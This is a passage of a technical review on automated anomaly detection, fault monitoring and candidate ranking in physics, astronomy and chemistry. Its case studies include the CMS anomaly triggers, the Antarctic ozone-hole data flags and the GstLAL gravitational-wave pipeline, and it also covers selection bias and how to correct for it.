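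The network has also found real faults. In data from 2018, it flagged a group of overactive towers and a dead one that the main live displays had missed at the time. SMARTHEP Network reports that the network has reduced the number of reported false alarms and simplified decisions for the detector experts.

Autoencoders did much worse in Wang's test, where they found about 3% of faulty blocks at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Wang's networks learned from many runs at once, and the normal differences between runs produced larger reconstruction errors than most of the faults did. Telling the network how much pileup there was did not help. The faults were also subtler than a dead tower, and histograms of reconstructed particles show them less directly than a map of hits. An autoencoder therefore seems to work best close to the hardware, with a picture that stays stable while the detector is healthy.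 (Even there it needs updating as conditions drift.)

How the software summarises the error also affects which faults it can detect. Suppose a network monitors 100 quantities and one is off by five standard deviations. The average squared error rises from 1 to 1.25, but chance alone moves it by about 0.14, so the fault is hard to see. The largest single error shows it clearly, because a healthy set of 100 contains a deviation that large only about once in 17,000 checks. However, the largest error can miss a small shift across a whole group of related quantities. *Anomaly Detection With Conditional Variational Autoencoders* (Pol, Berger and colleagues, 2020) describes a monitor for the CMS trigger that scores these two kinds of fault separately and raises an alarm if either score is high. The network also receives the trigger's known settings, so it does not treat a rare setting as a fault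 when the readings are right for that setting.

### Classifiers trained on simulated faults

If a team knows what faults look like, it can train a classifier to recognise them. Real examples are scarce, so the team usually must create its own. Bassa and colleagues trained their network, MEDIC, entirely on fast simulations of CMS in four states: working normally, or with the barrel, endcap or forward part of the hadron calorimeter switched off. The simulated collisions were the same in all four, so the network could learn to distinguish the states only from the detector's response.

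MEDIC's neural network analyzes windows of 30 successive events. To save time, it uses only 30 randomly chosen particle tracks and 30 calorimeter towers from each event, plus the event's missing energy. A window can contain events from several detector states, and the network estimates the share of each, so its output also indicates which part of the detector has failed. The final result is a vote across five copies of the network, trained on different parts of the data.

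The network identified the main state of a window correctly 90% of the time. But when it only had to separate normal from faulty windows, it wrongly flagged about 18% of the normal ones. If 2% of windows were faulty, only about one flag in ten would be right, even if the network caught every fault. Bassa and colleagues suggest raising an alarm only when several windows in a row are flagged, which they expect to reduce false alarms exponentially. That would require independent windows, but each of theirs starts one event after the last, so neighbouring windows share 29 of their 30 events. Requiring consecutive flags from windows that do not overlap would be a better test.

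These faults are also very large, and a missing calorimeter section would soon show up in an ordinary histogram. MEDIC is a proof of concept. Its main attraction is that a team could train such a network before a new detector has recorded any data. Bassa and colleagues expect a more detailed simulation, with realistic electronic signals, to improve its accuracy.

Wang's classifier was instead trained on real data with artificial faults added. The eight types of fault included dead calorimeter regions, noisy cells, wrong energy scales and missing muon sectors, each at three strengths. The classifier, a set of decision trees, uses 690 numbers that describe the size and shape of a block's deviations from the rest of its run but not their position. It can therefore recognise a fault in a part of the detector where the training data had none. It also uses data from the neighbouring blocks, since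 real faults tend to last.

This classifier found 43% of faulty blocks at a false-alarm rate of 1.0%. A test given the exact fault pattern would have found 63%, so many of the faults were too weak to detect in one block. The classifier found at most 1% of switched-off modules in the hadron calorimeter. If 2% of blocks were bad, about 47% of its flags would be correct, compared with 28% for the detector in the earlier example, because it raises fewer false alarms.

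The classifier was much worse at detecting types of fault that were missing from its training data. When Wang left out one type at a time and tested the classifier on it, the average detection rate fell to 18%. The table shows the results for the strongest version of three faults. For the last column, Wang replaced half of the artificial training faults with generic ones, such as particles missing from a random region.

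| Strongest version of the fault | Type in training | Type left out | Left out, with generic faults added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy calorimeter spot | 100% | 54% | 99–100% |
| Missing muon sector | 95% | 0% | 75% |
| Dead calorimeter region | 80% | 4% | 58% |

Surprisingly, the classifier missed these large faults. Wang suggests that it had learned to ignore deviations of this size because the only ones in the training data came from harmless oddities, such as the last block of a run. The generic faults raised the average for unfamiliar types to 34% and lowered the average for familiar ones by only three percentage points. This seems a good trade-off for a working experiment, which never has a complete list of its possible faults. However, the generic faults share the same broad mechanisms as the test faults, so the classifier could still do worse on a completely new kind of failure.

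### Air bubbles in a chemistry laboratory

Smaller instruments need quality checks too. In high-performance liquid chromatography, a pump pushes a dissolved sample through a packed column, and the substances in it come out at different times. An air bubble in the tubing can delay, distort or erase a substance's peak, and nobody is there to notice when robots run the experiments remotely.

Gusev, Kline and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning anomaly detection of automated HPLC experiments in the cloud laboratory*, trained a classifier to recognise bubbles from the pump's pressure over time. They started with about 25,000 past experiments, among which an expert had found 93 with bubbles. They used a first model to search the rest for likely and doubtful cases, had the expert label those, and repeated the search with a better model. After three rounds of labelling, they had 700 experiments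 with bubbles, and they trained the final model on these and 7,000 normal ones.

The team then tested the model on 967 new experiments, all labelled by an expert. Its accuracy was 0.96 and its F1 score 0.92. The F1 score combines purity and completeness:

F1 = 2 × purity × completeness / (purity + completeness)

Both figures depend on how common bubbles were. An accuracy of 0.96 means the model made about 39 mistakes, and an F1 score of 0.92 then implies that it correctly identified roughly 220 experiments with bubbles. About a quarter of the new experiments therefore had bubbles, while the team had expected about 1%. If the mistakes were evenly split between missed bubbles and false alarms, the model wrongly flagged just under 3% of normal experiments. If only 1% of experiments had contained bubbles, as expected, only about a quarter of its flags would have been right.

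The model proved most useful for checking the instruments. One of eight machines had clearly higher bubble scores than the others, and technicians found faulty valves in its pump. After they replaced the valves, high scores became less common. The laboratory's routine weekly or monthly tests appear to have been less sensitive to this kind of fault. An average over more than 100 experiments can reveal a problem even when many individual flags are uncertain.

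### Several opinions side by side

Benslama's system, ARGUS, runs four monitors and keeps their results separate. The first checks data against fixed limits set by experts, and its result takes precedence. The second uses machine learning, the third extrapolates trends to warn when a channel is about to cross a limit, and the fourth compares histograms. The system lists the channels on which the monitors' results differ so that experts can look at those first.

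The machine-learning monitor is an isolation forest. It divides the channels again and again at random values of their measurements, and a channel that ends up alone after only a few divisions is unusual. Benslama tested it and the expert limits on simulated electronic pulses with eight kinds of fault, some deliberately too weak to detect:

| Fault | Machine learning | Expert limits |
|---|---|---|
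| Dead channel | 100% | 54% |
| Random noise | 94% | 57% |
| Bursts of noise | 88% | 59% |
| Clipped pulses | 56% | 0% |
| Changed gain | 45% | 62% |
| Delayed extra pulses | 30% | 0% |
| Reduced light | 22% | 0% |
| Shifted pulses | 21% | 0% |

The limits detected none of four fault types because they apply only to the fraction of good pulses, the noise and the calibration constant, which those faults don't change. They did better than machine learning on changed gain because they apply directly to the affected number. Overall, machine learning found 54% of the faults and the limits found 33%. Neither raised a false alarm on 80 healthy examples, but a monitor with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 4% could also pass a test that small.

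The trend monitor flagged one slowly drifting channel that never crossed a limit. In another channel, it flagged rising noise several runs before the noise crossed the expert limit.

All these results come from an artificial detector with 32 channels, whose normal behaviour is much steadier than a real one's. On the ATLAS data, an isolation forest that compared blocks across runs found 1.3% of faults at a false-alarm rate of 1%, hardly better than chance. Two experiments are evaluating ARGUS but have not yet decided whether to adopt it.

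Wang's results give some support for keeping verdicts separate. A combined detector that raised an alarm whenever either the classifier or a simpler search did found 22.5% of unfamiliar faults, compared with 18% for the classifier alone. But the two methods had to share the same allowance of false alarms, which lowered detection of familiar faults by four percentage points. Once the classifier had been trained on generic faults, adding the simpler search reduced detection of both kinds. Showing the verdicts separately avoids a fixed rule for combining them, although someone still has to review the disagreements.

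### Faults that look normal

A monitor can accept bad data if its training data contained the same fault. This could happen with the CMS hadron calorimeter maps in which a section had lost power. Pol and colleagues warn that a network can store too much information about such faults, which makes it worse at detecting them.

The chromatography monitor could have a similar weakness. Experts had confirmed only 261 of its 7,000 normal examples. The rest were experiments that an earlier model had given a bubble probability below 5%. If that model also gave some unusual kind of bubble a probability below 5%, the final model learned to classify those bubbles as normal. The test on 967 fully labelled experiments would reveal this only if it included enough of those bubbles.

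The opposite error, rejecting good data, can happen when conditions change harmlessly. In one certified ATLAS run, Wang's classifier flagged 79 of the 140 blocks that had no artificial faults, including all of the last 43. A change in the trigger's settings during the run might explain this, but the public data are not enough to tell. This error can also happen when the instrument records something nobody has seen before.

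### Low ozone over Antarctica

The best-known example comes from NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite. In May 1985, Joe Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their Halley station was falling sharply every spring. The satellite had measured ozone since 1978, but NASA had announced no such decline. According to the popular account, NASA's software had discarded the low values as errors, and its scientists found them only when they rechecked the data after Farman's paper.

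Bhartia and McPeters, who worked on the NASA data, give a different account in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (2018). The software did flag the low values. It calculated ozone by comparing the satellite's readings with 21 standard atmospheres, which ranged from 200 to 650 Dobson units (100 units equal a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick at the ground). Values far outside this range were unreliable. *What did NASA know?* (Gavin, 2017) says the software flagged values below 180 units.

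But the team noticed the flags quickly. Data processing was running months behind, so the software did not process the October 1983 readings until June 1984. Bhartia and McPeters write that the team found the problem within hours and analysed it within days. They ruled out a fault in the satellite and looked for ground measurements. The South Pole station had reported normal values of about 300 units, almost twice the satellite's. The station's values were wrong; according to Gavin, its operators had read the wrong channels on their instrument, and the group withdrew the figures in 1986.

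New South Pole data confirmed the satellite's low values in October 1984. In December, the NASA team submitted a summary for a conference in August 1985, but Farman's paper appeared before the conference. In October 1983, Farman's colleague Jonathan Shanklin had written to another NASA centre to ask whether satellites could confirm low readings at Halley. His letter could have brought the two groups together much earlier, but there is no record that his question reached the ozone team.

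Bhartia and McPeters have an interest in defending their team, and Farman remembered events differently. In an interview that a reader quotes below Gavin's article, he said that the software had flagged about 70% of the October data and that nobody was looking. But he also thought NASA knew about the low values by about January 1985. The conference summary supports the NASA account on the main point, since the team wrote it five months before Farman's paper appeared. Most of the delay came from slow processing and a bad reference measurement. The flagged readings still existed, so the team could extend the standard atmospheres to lower values and recalculate the ozone.

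### A noise burst during a neutron-star merger

The gravitational-wave signal GW170817, from two merging neutron stars, reached Earth on 17 August 2017. LIGO's detector in Livingston, Louisiana, recorded it clearly, but about a second before the merger the detector's electronics produced a short, loud burst of noise. Such bursts are common, and automatic checks keep them out of the search, so the live search registered the signal only in LIGO's other detector, in Hanford, Washington.

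A satellite had detected a burst of gamma rays less than two seconds after the merger, so people had good reason to inspect the Livingston data themselves. A plot of frequency against time showed the signal as a long rising curve, with the noise burst as a narrow spike across it. The team cut out the short stretch around the spike and reran the search, which confirmed the signal in both detectors. They later modelled the noise burst and subtracted it from the recorded data.

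The automatic check had correctly detected the noise. But the noise burst lasted only a fraction of a second, while the signal stayed in the detector's sensitive range for more than a minute, so the data around the burst were still valuable. Without the Livingston data, astronomers would have had to search a much larger area of sky for the merger's light.

### Flagging or deleting

In both cases the flag was justified, and the scientists could recover the measurement because the software had not deleted it. A monitor should therefore normally attach its flag or score to the data and let each user decide what to exclude. The chromatography laboratory does this by storing the bubble score with each experiment. Gusev and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of bubbles do not appreciably affect what their routine tests measure, so deleting every flagged experiment would mostly discard good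 data.

Flags are most useful when they cover as little data as possible. ATLAS flags individual events during noise bursts in its liquid-argon calorimeter, so analyses can drop those events and keep the rest of that minute's data. Checking whole blocks would be a poor substitute. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, Wang's detectors found only 6–7% of the certified blocks in which at least 1% of events carried this flag. Benslama similarly plans for ARGUS to judge parts of a run separately, so that an experiment could discard only the affected part.

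Someone also has to monitor how much data the software flags. Farman complained that the ozone software had no message reporting what share of a month's data it had set aside. Counting flagged data takes almost no effort, and a jump from 1% to 70% in one region needs an explanation, whether the cause is a broken sensor or a change in the atmosphere. ATLAS run 300908, where the share was 100%, would have stood out in a similar count.

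An experiment that cannot store everything it flags can at least keep a random sample of it, with the flags attached.

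## Ranking data for storage and follow-up

An autoencoder that flags unusual data as possibly faulty can also flag them as possibly interesting. Since 2024, CMS has used two such networks to help decide which collisions to keep. Telescope teams also have to choose, because they find far more objects than they can observe again. Software ranks the candidates, and teams go as far down the list as storage or telescope time allows, so candidates below that point get no further attention.

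### Two anomaly triggers at CMS

The first stage of the CMS trigger has 141 purpose-built selections for signs such as an energetic muon or a large total energy. CMS would lose a new kind of event that matched none of them. *Unsupervised anomaly detection for real-time data acquisition in the CMS experiment* (CMS Collaboration, 2026) describes two networks, AXOL1TL and CICADA, that now run alongside these selections.

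AXOL1TL scores particles that the trigger has already reconstructed. Its inputs are the momentum and direction of up to ten jets, four muons and four electrons or photons, plus the missing transverse momentum, an imbalance that can mean a particle escaped undetected. The network is a variational autoencoder. Its encoder summarises each event x as eight bell curves with means μ and widths σ, and its decoder uses them to build a reconstruction x̂. Zipper (2023), in *Testing a Neural Network for Anomaly Detection in the CMS Global Trigger*, gives the quantity that training minimises:

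(1 − β)‖x − x̂‖² + β · ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second, summed over the eight curves, pulls each mean towards 0 and each width towards 1. β sets the balance between the two terms. Typical collisions therefore tend to have means near zero, and unusual ones have means further away. The 2024 version used the sum of the eight squared means as its anomaly score. The decoder could then be left off the chip, which halved the network's size and delay, according to Quinnan (2025), in *Anomaly Detection in the CMS L1 Trigger with AXOL1TL*.

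CICADA works on calorimeter energies before the trigger has assembled them into particles. *Real-time Anomaly Detection at the L1 Trigger of CMS Experiment* (Gandrakota, 2024) describes CICADA's input as a picture of 18 × 14 regions. A full autoencoder for such pictures would be too slow, so the team trained one as a "teacher" and then trained a much smaller "student" network to predict the teacher's reconstruction error. The student returns this prediction as a score in about 81 nanoseconds, without reconstructing the picture. It can respond to a spray of weak energy deposits that never form a jet.

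Both networks learned from zero-bias data, which CMS records with a random trigger, so nobody had to specify what a new particle should look like.

### Setting a threshold from the rate

A supernova search team can choose a threshold by measuring completeness on known supernovae. Nobody has examples of unknown physics, so CMS bases its threshold on the number of events per second it can handle. Zipper's team took 10.5 million zero-bias events, trained AXOL1TL on half of them and used the other half to calculate how many events per second would pass at each score threshold.

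At 30 million collisions a second, each of those 5.25 million events represents about 5.7 collisions a second. A threshold that accepts 1,000 events a second would sit just below the 175th-highest score, and one that accepts about 10 a second would sit just below the second-highest. A sample of this size could therefore set the strictest thresholds only very roughly.

Quinnan lists five AXOL1TL thresholds, with target rates of 1,000, 400, 200, 100 and 10 events per second. In the 2024 set-up that Gandrakota describes, events above the 200-per-second threshold were stored with reduced information, and those above the 10-per-second threshold were fully reconstructed.

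None of these rates measures completeness. A threshold that accepts 200 events a second might keep 60% of one new kind of event and 0.1% of another. Neither fraction would noticeably affect the rate, because both kinds of event would be far too rare.

Physicists can measure completeness only for signals they simulate. One of Zipper's examples is a Higgs boson that decays through two light particles into four b quarks. With AXOL1TL added, the 2023 triggers kept 46% more of these decays at 1,000 events a second, 100% more at 5,000 and 133% more at 10,000. These gains are relative, so if the older triggers had kept 10 of every 100 such decays, the new totals would be about 15, 20 and 23. The lowest of these rates is five times the 200 a second in the 2024 set-up, so the gain in the stored data was probably smaller.

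### What CMS kept in 2024

During 2024 the two triggers selected more than four billion events. At least 80% of these also passed another first-level selection, but almost 740 million did not, and CMS would have lost those without the two triggers. Vami (2026), in *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment*, reports that the extra events made up less than 1% of the total first-level rate, which is a small increase for a new kind of data set.

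Both triggers tend to select events with many particles, high total energy and large missing momentum, which the CMS Collaboration acknowledges the standard triggers typically collect already. What counts as unusual also depends on the network's training data. Quinnan notes a dip in the selected events where two energetic jets dominate, because such events are common enough in the trigger's data to seem less anomalous. The events that only the anomaly triggers kept lie mostly below the energy thresholds of the standard selections, so a search for new physics would do best to start there.

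Pileup, the simultaneous collisions that add particles and energy, also affects the ranking. Quinnan reports a strong correlation between pileup and the AXOL1TL score, so the same rare process is more likely to be selected when pileup is high. A CMS search on stored data dealt with a similar problem by varying the threshold with the mass of the jet pair, so that heavy pairs did not count as anomalous just for being rare. Varying the threshold with pileup could correct for this effect in the same way, although it would add another setting to record.

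In 2025 CMS introduced the fifth version of AXOL1TL. *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation* (Giacalone, 2026) explains that this version adds a network that first extracts features from the event, and that it redefines the score as the squared reconstruction error. At the same total rate, it keeps a larger share of events than the fourth version did for most simulated signals. However, a score of 300 does not mean the same thing in 2024 and 2025, and one version may keep an event that the other rejects. An analysis that combines both years has to treat them as two selections, each with its own completeness.

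ATLAS has introduced its own anomaly trigger, GELATO, more gradually. *Machine Learning on Heterogeneous, Edge, and Quantum Hardware for Particle Physics (ML-HEQUPP)* reports that the team first monitored the trigger's rate without letting it make decisions, then enabled it at about one event a second. Giacalone's 2026 review still gives that rate for the first stage, compared with a target of 500 events a second.

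### Known particles and simulated signals

As a check, CMS plotted the combined mass of muon pairs in the events AXOL1TL selected. Two known particles, the J/ψ and the Z boson, appear as clear peaks. The Z, which is heavier and rarer, stands out more strongly than in randomly selected data. The peaks show that the trigger selects real collisions with well-measured muons and that its scores have some physical meaning.

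Vami concludes that the algorithm "concentrates on exactly the events a physicist would consider interesting". That seems too strong. A Z boson often produces two energetic muons, which ordinary muon triggers also target, and a new particle that decays into a few soft ones might get an unremarkable score. The plot also gives no information about the interesting events that AXOL1TL rejected. CMS Collaboration states that it is not a search for new particles.

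Simulated signals measure how much the trigger rejects, but only for theories somebody has thought of. They have the same weakness as the injections that left Rubin's first classifier unable to recognise variable stars. They also become a less independent test each time a team uses them to choose between versions. CMS reports how well each score separates signals from both real and simulated background, because the two differ.

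Tests on stored data give some idea of how much sensitivity a search loses by being general. Vami describes five anomaly-detection methods that CMS applied to pairs of jets recorded from 2016 to 2018. In tests with added signals, all five were more sensitive than a search that ignored the jets' internal structure, but less sensitive than a search designed for the specific signal. None found a significant excess in the real data. One type of method also rediscovered the top quark in real jets without labels. That result supports general anomaly searches, but the method compares two large samples of stored events, so it could not run in a trigger that scores one event at a time.

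### Ranking alerts and asteroids

Rubin sends its alerts to seven brokers. Rehemtulla and colleagues describe how they differ. For example, ALeRCE and Fink run models for particular kinds of object, while ANTARES lets astronomers write their own filters. A filter is a fixed list of conditions, such as good image sharpness, rapid fading or no catalogued star at the same position. Astronomers look through the alerts that pass and request spectra of the best ones. A filter rejects any alert that fails even one condition. A rule against catalogued stars removes most variable stars, as intended, but also any supernova that lies behind a star.

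Rehemtulla and colleagues expect discoveries to grow much faster than the capacity for spectroscopy, so most of Rubin's transients will never get a spectrum.

Astronomers who track near-Earth objects (asteroids and comets that come within 1.3 times the Earth's distance from the Sun) have a similar shortage. A survey typically sees a new object two to four times in a night, which gives its position, motion and brightness but not its distance. A program called digest2 scores each candidate from 0 to 100, and the Minor Planet Center, which collects these observations, normally posts candidates that score at least 65 for other telescopes to follow up. In *A Bayesian Approach to Prioritizing the Follow-Up of Near-Earth Objects*, Singh, Jurić and Ivezić (2026) cite a simulation in which Rubin alone adds about 129 candidates a night, roughly eight times the present number, of which only about 11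 (8.3%) are near-Earth objects.

Singh and colleagues propose a replacement called pneo. It goes through all the distances and speeds along the line of sight that fit the observations and give an orbit around the Sun. For each, it looks up how many objects a model of the Solar System contains on that orbit. If Λ is the total for each group, the probability is

P = Λ(near-Earth) / [Λ(near-Earth) + Λ(other)]

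At greater distances, a small patch of sky covers more space and a small range of apparent motion covers more possible velocities. To account for this, the sum needs a factor that grows as the fourth power of the distance. Because digest2 leaves this factor out, it gives nearby orbits too much weight, which causes most of its false positives.

Unlike the digest2 score, P is a real probability. On 800,000 simulated candidates, pneo predicted 10,543 near-Earth objects and the sample contained 10,550. At the same completeness, its selection was 96% pure, compared with 48% for digest2. The gain was smaller on real data, where pneo's selections were 1.4 to 1.7 times purer than digest2's on Rubin data and 1.14 times purer on candidates that the Minor Planet Center had posted. Singh and colleagues explain that the advantage grows with depth because most of the faint background asteroids are still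 undiscovered.

The original population model excluded objects beyond a certain intrinsic faintness, so pneo could not calculate a probability for 11 of 499 real candidates that lay entirely beyond that limit. All 11 were near-Earth objects, typically small, close and fast-moving, and were among the most important candidates. Singh and colleagues extended the model, and all 11 then scored 1. Objects more than 100 times as far away as the Sun can get a false score of 1, but they are rare and move slowly, so they are easy to recognise.

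### A learned scheduler at the Blanco telescope

In June 2026, a trained model decided where the 4-metre Blanco telescope in Chile should point. Hur, Drlica-Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *From Historical Schedules to On-Sky Control*, trained it on 553 nights from six years of the Dark Energy Survey and set aside another 68 for testing. Before each exposure, the model scores every allowed combination of 6,080 patches of sky and five colour filters and picks the one with the highest score. The training method, behaviour cloning, rewards the model for matching the original schedule's choices.

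In *The Telescope That Points Itself*, a press account of the trials, Thompson (2026) says the model learned from what astronomers did and now performs about as well as a human. But the survey's schedules came from obstac, a program with expert-written rules, and Hur and colleagues compare their model with that program. Thompson also mentions two observing campaigns, whereas Hur and colleagues report results from one half-night.

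They judged performance mainly by how useful each exposure was:

t_eff = η² (0.9″ / FWHM)² (b_dark / b)

Here η is the fraction of light that gets through the atmosphere, FWHM is the width of a star's blurred image in arcseconds, and b is the brightness of the sky, which is compared with a dark reference, b_dark. A 100-second exposure with t_eff = 0.75 is equivalent to a 75-second exposure under standard conditions.

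When the model made single decisions in situations from the test nights, it chose the same filter as obstac 61% of the time and pointed within 5 degrees of obstac's choice 81% of the time. The average t_eff was 0.672 for both. The team then let the model schedule whole simulated nights, so that each choice affected the next. Its t_eff was 6.9% lower than obstac's, with an uncertainty of 3.4 percentage points. The gap grew from close to zero at the start of the night to about 13% by the end. The model tended to make short moves, and it probably kept observing a region of sky as that region sank towards the horizon, where the telescope looks through more air. It also covered the survey area less evenly than obstac.

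On 24 June, the model controlled the telescope for 5.2 hours and took 149 exposures with an average t_eff of 0.75. When the same model scheduled that night in the simulator, the average was also 0.75, and 92% of the combinations of field and filter were the same. This shows that the simulator was accurate that night, but not that the schedule was as good as an expert's, because nobody calculated what obstac would have achieved in the same hours. The 0.75 is higher than obstac's average on the test nights, but the weather on 24 June was particularly good for the season. Hur and colleagues say that the model needs trials on more nights, in other seasons and in worse weather.

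### Only selected objects get labels

The Blanco model learned only from the places where obstac had pointed the telescope. Hur and colleagues can estimate what the telescope would have recorded elsewhere, because formulas predict sky brightness and image sharpness fairly well, but no such formula exists for the type of a supernova that nobody observed.

Supernova classifiers are therefore prone to selective labelling, the feedback loop in which each model learns only from objects that an earlier one chose.

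Selective labelling also affects the test of pneo on candidates that the Minor Planet Center had posted. Near-Earth objects that digest2 scored below 65 are largely missing from that sample, so the test cannot measure how many of them pneo would have found. The feedback loop affects pneo less because pneo calculates its probabilities from a population model and does not train on follow-up results.

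### Weighting by the chance of selection

If a team knows each object's probability p of being selected, it can correct for the bias by counting every selected object as 1/p objects. An object with p = 0.05 has a 5% chance of counting as 20 and a 95% chance of counting as zero, so on average it counts as one. The same is true for any p above zero, so the weighted total is correct on average.

Suppose a survey finds 1,000 transients in a month, of which 100 belong to a rare kind that its ranker tends to score low. The team draws its targets at random, with a chance of 0.5 for objects with high scores and 0.05 for the others. On average, it gets:

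| Score | p | Transients | Rare ones | Spectra | Rare ones with spectra | Weighted count of rare ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.5 | 600 | 20 | 300 | 10 | 10 × 2 = 20 |
| Low | 0.05 | 400 | 80 | 20 | 4 | 4 × 20 = 80 |
| All | | 1,000 | 100 | 320 | 14 | 100 |

The rare kind makes up 14 of 320 spectra (4.4%) before weighting and 100 of 1,000 (the correct 10%) after it. The weighted estimate is imprecise because about four objects, each counted as 20, contribute about 80 of the estimated 100. If the draws are independent, the standard error of that estimate is √(20 × 0.5/0.5 + 80 × 0.95/0.05), or about 39, so a single month could easily give 60 or 140.

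The same bias would affect the next model. Suppose a transient's changes in brightness are ten times as likely for the rare kind as for the ordinary one. With the true proportions of 100 to 900, the chance that it is rare is 1,000 / (1,000 + 900), or 53%. A model that learned the proportions from the unweighted spectra, 14 to 306, would give 31%. If the team follows up the objects with the highest estimated chance of being rare, this one drops down the list, and the next training set contains even fewer like it.

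Suppose the team takes no spectra of the 400 low-scoring objects, so p = 0 for them. It still gets 300 spectra, including 10 of rare objects, which the weights scale up to 20 out of 600. But it would get the same spectra whether the low-scoring group contained no rare objects or 400, so no weighting or later analysis of those spectra can show how many it contains.

A fixed threshold keeps every event above it (p = 1) and none below it (p = 0), so all the weights equal 1 and change nothing. Weighting works only if some of the selection is random. ATLAS used this kind of weighted data to train GELATO on collisions from 2024, with weights on the rare events so that the whole sample represented collisions without bias.

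### Comparing the remedies

The most direct remedy is to reserve some capacity for random choices. In the example, 20 of the 320 spectra, or 6%, went to low-scoring objects, and without them there would have been no low-scoring objects to weight. A survey should draw these targets from candidates that have passed basic checks, because most alerts are asteroids or artefacts and would take up most of the observing time. Objects that fail the checks still have p = 0, so the checks should be loose. In a trigger, the zero-bias data provide the random sample, although p is so small that a very rare kind of event may never appear in it.

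The value of p also has to include the chance that the observation succeeds. If half the spectra of faint objects are too noisy to classify, a faint object with a 0.05 chance of selection has a 0.025 chance of getting a label, so its weight should be 40.

A scheduler like the Blanco one could easily include random choice. Hur and colleagues found that long moves were about as common in the probabilities the model assigned to its options as in obstac's schedules. They almost disappeared because the software always took the most probable option, which was usually nearby. Choosing options at random according to their probabilities would bring long moves back, but also lead to some poor choices.

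A second ranker can catch objects that the first one misses. If each misses 20% of a class, together they miss 4% if their mistakes are independent, but still 20% if they miss the same objects. AXOL1TL and CICADA use different inputs, and each has recorded events that the standard triggers would not have kept. But both were trained on zero-bias data and both favour crowded events, so their mistakes are probably not independent. Rehemtulla and colleagues would like the brokers to specialise, because many now offer similar services. That would save work, but it would also leave fewer rankings of the same objects to compare. Even with several good rankers, any object they all reject has p = 0.

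Publishing selection probabilities takes the least work. For each event, the team records the score, the model version, the threshold and any random factor, so that others can calculate the weights. The published number has to be the true chance of selection. The Blanco model's probabilities would be misleading, for example, because the software always takes the top option, so that option's true probability is 1 and every other option's is 0. Astronomers who choose targets by eye don't record a selection probability.

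Even with a fixed threshold, it can be hard to reconstruct exactly which events a trigger would have kept. In a test that Zipper describes, the hardware accepted 21,236 events at one threshold and a software copy accepted 21,229, but the two disagreed about 253 individual events. The disagreements clustered near the thresholds, probably because of rounding.

Publication alone cannot fill a gap in the data, and a second ranker narrows it by an unknown amount. A team that can add only one new measure should therefore reserve a few percent of its capacity for random selections and record their probabilities as it makes them, which takes almost no extra resources. A second ranker is worth adding when the team already knows of a class that the first one ranks poorly.

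## Monitoring a running pipeline

A random sample of events can correct the bias in a training set and also help a team check a live pipeline. The team has to check both that the software is running, which standard tools can show, and that its decisions are right. Checking the decisions is harder because somebody has to know the right decision for at least some events.

The GstLAL search for gravitational waves illustrates the difference. It is a real-time pipeline that relies mainly on matched filtering rather than machine learning, but its team has published both its operating record and a comparison with later analysis.

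### Heartbeats, service checks and uptime

GstLAL divides its bank of precomputed signals among many jobs that analyse the same data in parallel. Adhicary and colleagues describe several overlapping checks on these jobs. Each job regularly sends a heartbeat, a short time-stamped record of its state, to a database. Icinga, the program that runs the team's service checks, raises an alert if a job's latest heartbeat is too old. Icinga also contacts each job directly over the network, which can reveal a job that has partly hung but still sends heartbeats. The two halves of the bank each cover the full range of signals and run at separate computing centres, so a power cut at one centre does not stop the search.

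In the first two parts of the fourth observing run, the search had an effective uptime of 98%. Over the whole run, the jobs analysed an average of 97.6% of the available data, and each analysed at least 93%. The worst losses were in data from LIGO's Livingston detector, after cooling and power problems at one computing centre corrupted some files.

Some jobs stall or repeat an error without setting off an alert. Adhicary and colleagues call these problems silent failures, using the term in a narrower sense. To catch them, their automation program, Sherlog, scans the logs once a day and posts a list of affected jobs with the type and time of each error. The scan can't detect a job that runs normally but ranks a real signal too low.

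### What only later analysis showed

Later analysis gave 86 candidates from the first part of the run a false-alarm rate below one per year, but only 88% of them had counted as significant in real time. GstLAL had uploaded a live candidate for each of the 86, but it had assigned the other 12% false-alarm rates too high to count as significant.

Adhicary and colleagues attribute these misses to the better information available later, including a longer record of the noise, updated calibration and more detailed reports on data quality. A live search could not have had all of this, so the misses don't necessarily mean the pipeline was faulty. They do show that uptime measures only a small part of a search's reliability. If 2.4% of the data go unanalysed, the search loses about 2.4% of the signals it could have found, but the share of strong candidates it ranked too low was almost five times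 as large.

Other misses had more specific causes. Over the whole run, experts accepted 254 candidates as plausible, and GstLAL's main search uploaded nothing for four of them:

- Only a search that doesn't use precomputed signals found one of them.
- A loud burst of noise in the Virgo detector hid another.
- The third was a weak candidate that experts upgraded after telescopes saw a new transient that might have been related.
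- The fourth came from another team's search for unusually light objects, in a range that GstLAL's own search for such objects did not cover.

None of these would have interrupted a heartbeat.

The live classifications agreed with the catalogue for 79 of the 85 candidates compared (93%). However, the catalogue lists 79 of those 85 as pairs of black holes, so a program that gave every candidate that label would also have scored 93%. In five of the six disagreements, the live search classified the candidate as a pair of black holes and the later analysis classified it as noise. The sixth was S231123cg, the real signal that the live search classified as noise. The comparison included no pairs of neutron stars, which GstLAL often misclassified in tests with artificial signals.

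The network's newest catalogue, *GWTC-5.0* (2026), allows a similar comparison for the second part of the run, for all the live searches together. It contains 104 strong candidates from that part. The live searches had reported 94 of them (90%) as significant and seven with low significance, and had missed the other three. Live searches sometimes lose data because of network or computing problems, and later searches can recover that data. The catalogue gives this group of candidates a purity of about 88%, so some of the apparent misses may not be real signals.

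*GWTC-5.0* is dated June 2026, 17 months after the period it covers ended. A team needs to notice a failing search much sooner than that, so it needs monitors that work during the run.

### Drift statistics on inputs and scores

A drift statistic measures how much recent data differ from data taken in a reference period. It needs no labels, so a team can calculate one for every input and for the model's score. A common choice is the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, already familiar from the histogram checks. Its statistic is

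D = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

where F₁(x) and F₂(x) are the fractions of each sample with a value of x or less. For example, if 52% of last month's scores were below 0.3 and 56% of tonight's are, D is at least 0.04. When both samples contain n independent events from the same distribution, D exceeds 1.95 √(2/n) only about 0.1% of the time. For n = 10,000 this limit is 0.028, so a D of 0.04 would raise an alarm.

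An alarm of this kind does not necessarily mean anything is wrong. In the CMS run that Emami and colleagues used, falling pileup changed both the scale and the shape of the jet-energy distribution within hours, even though the detector was working normally. A fairer comparison would use earlier data with the same pileup.

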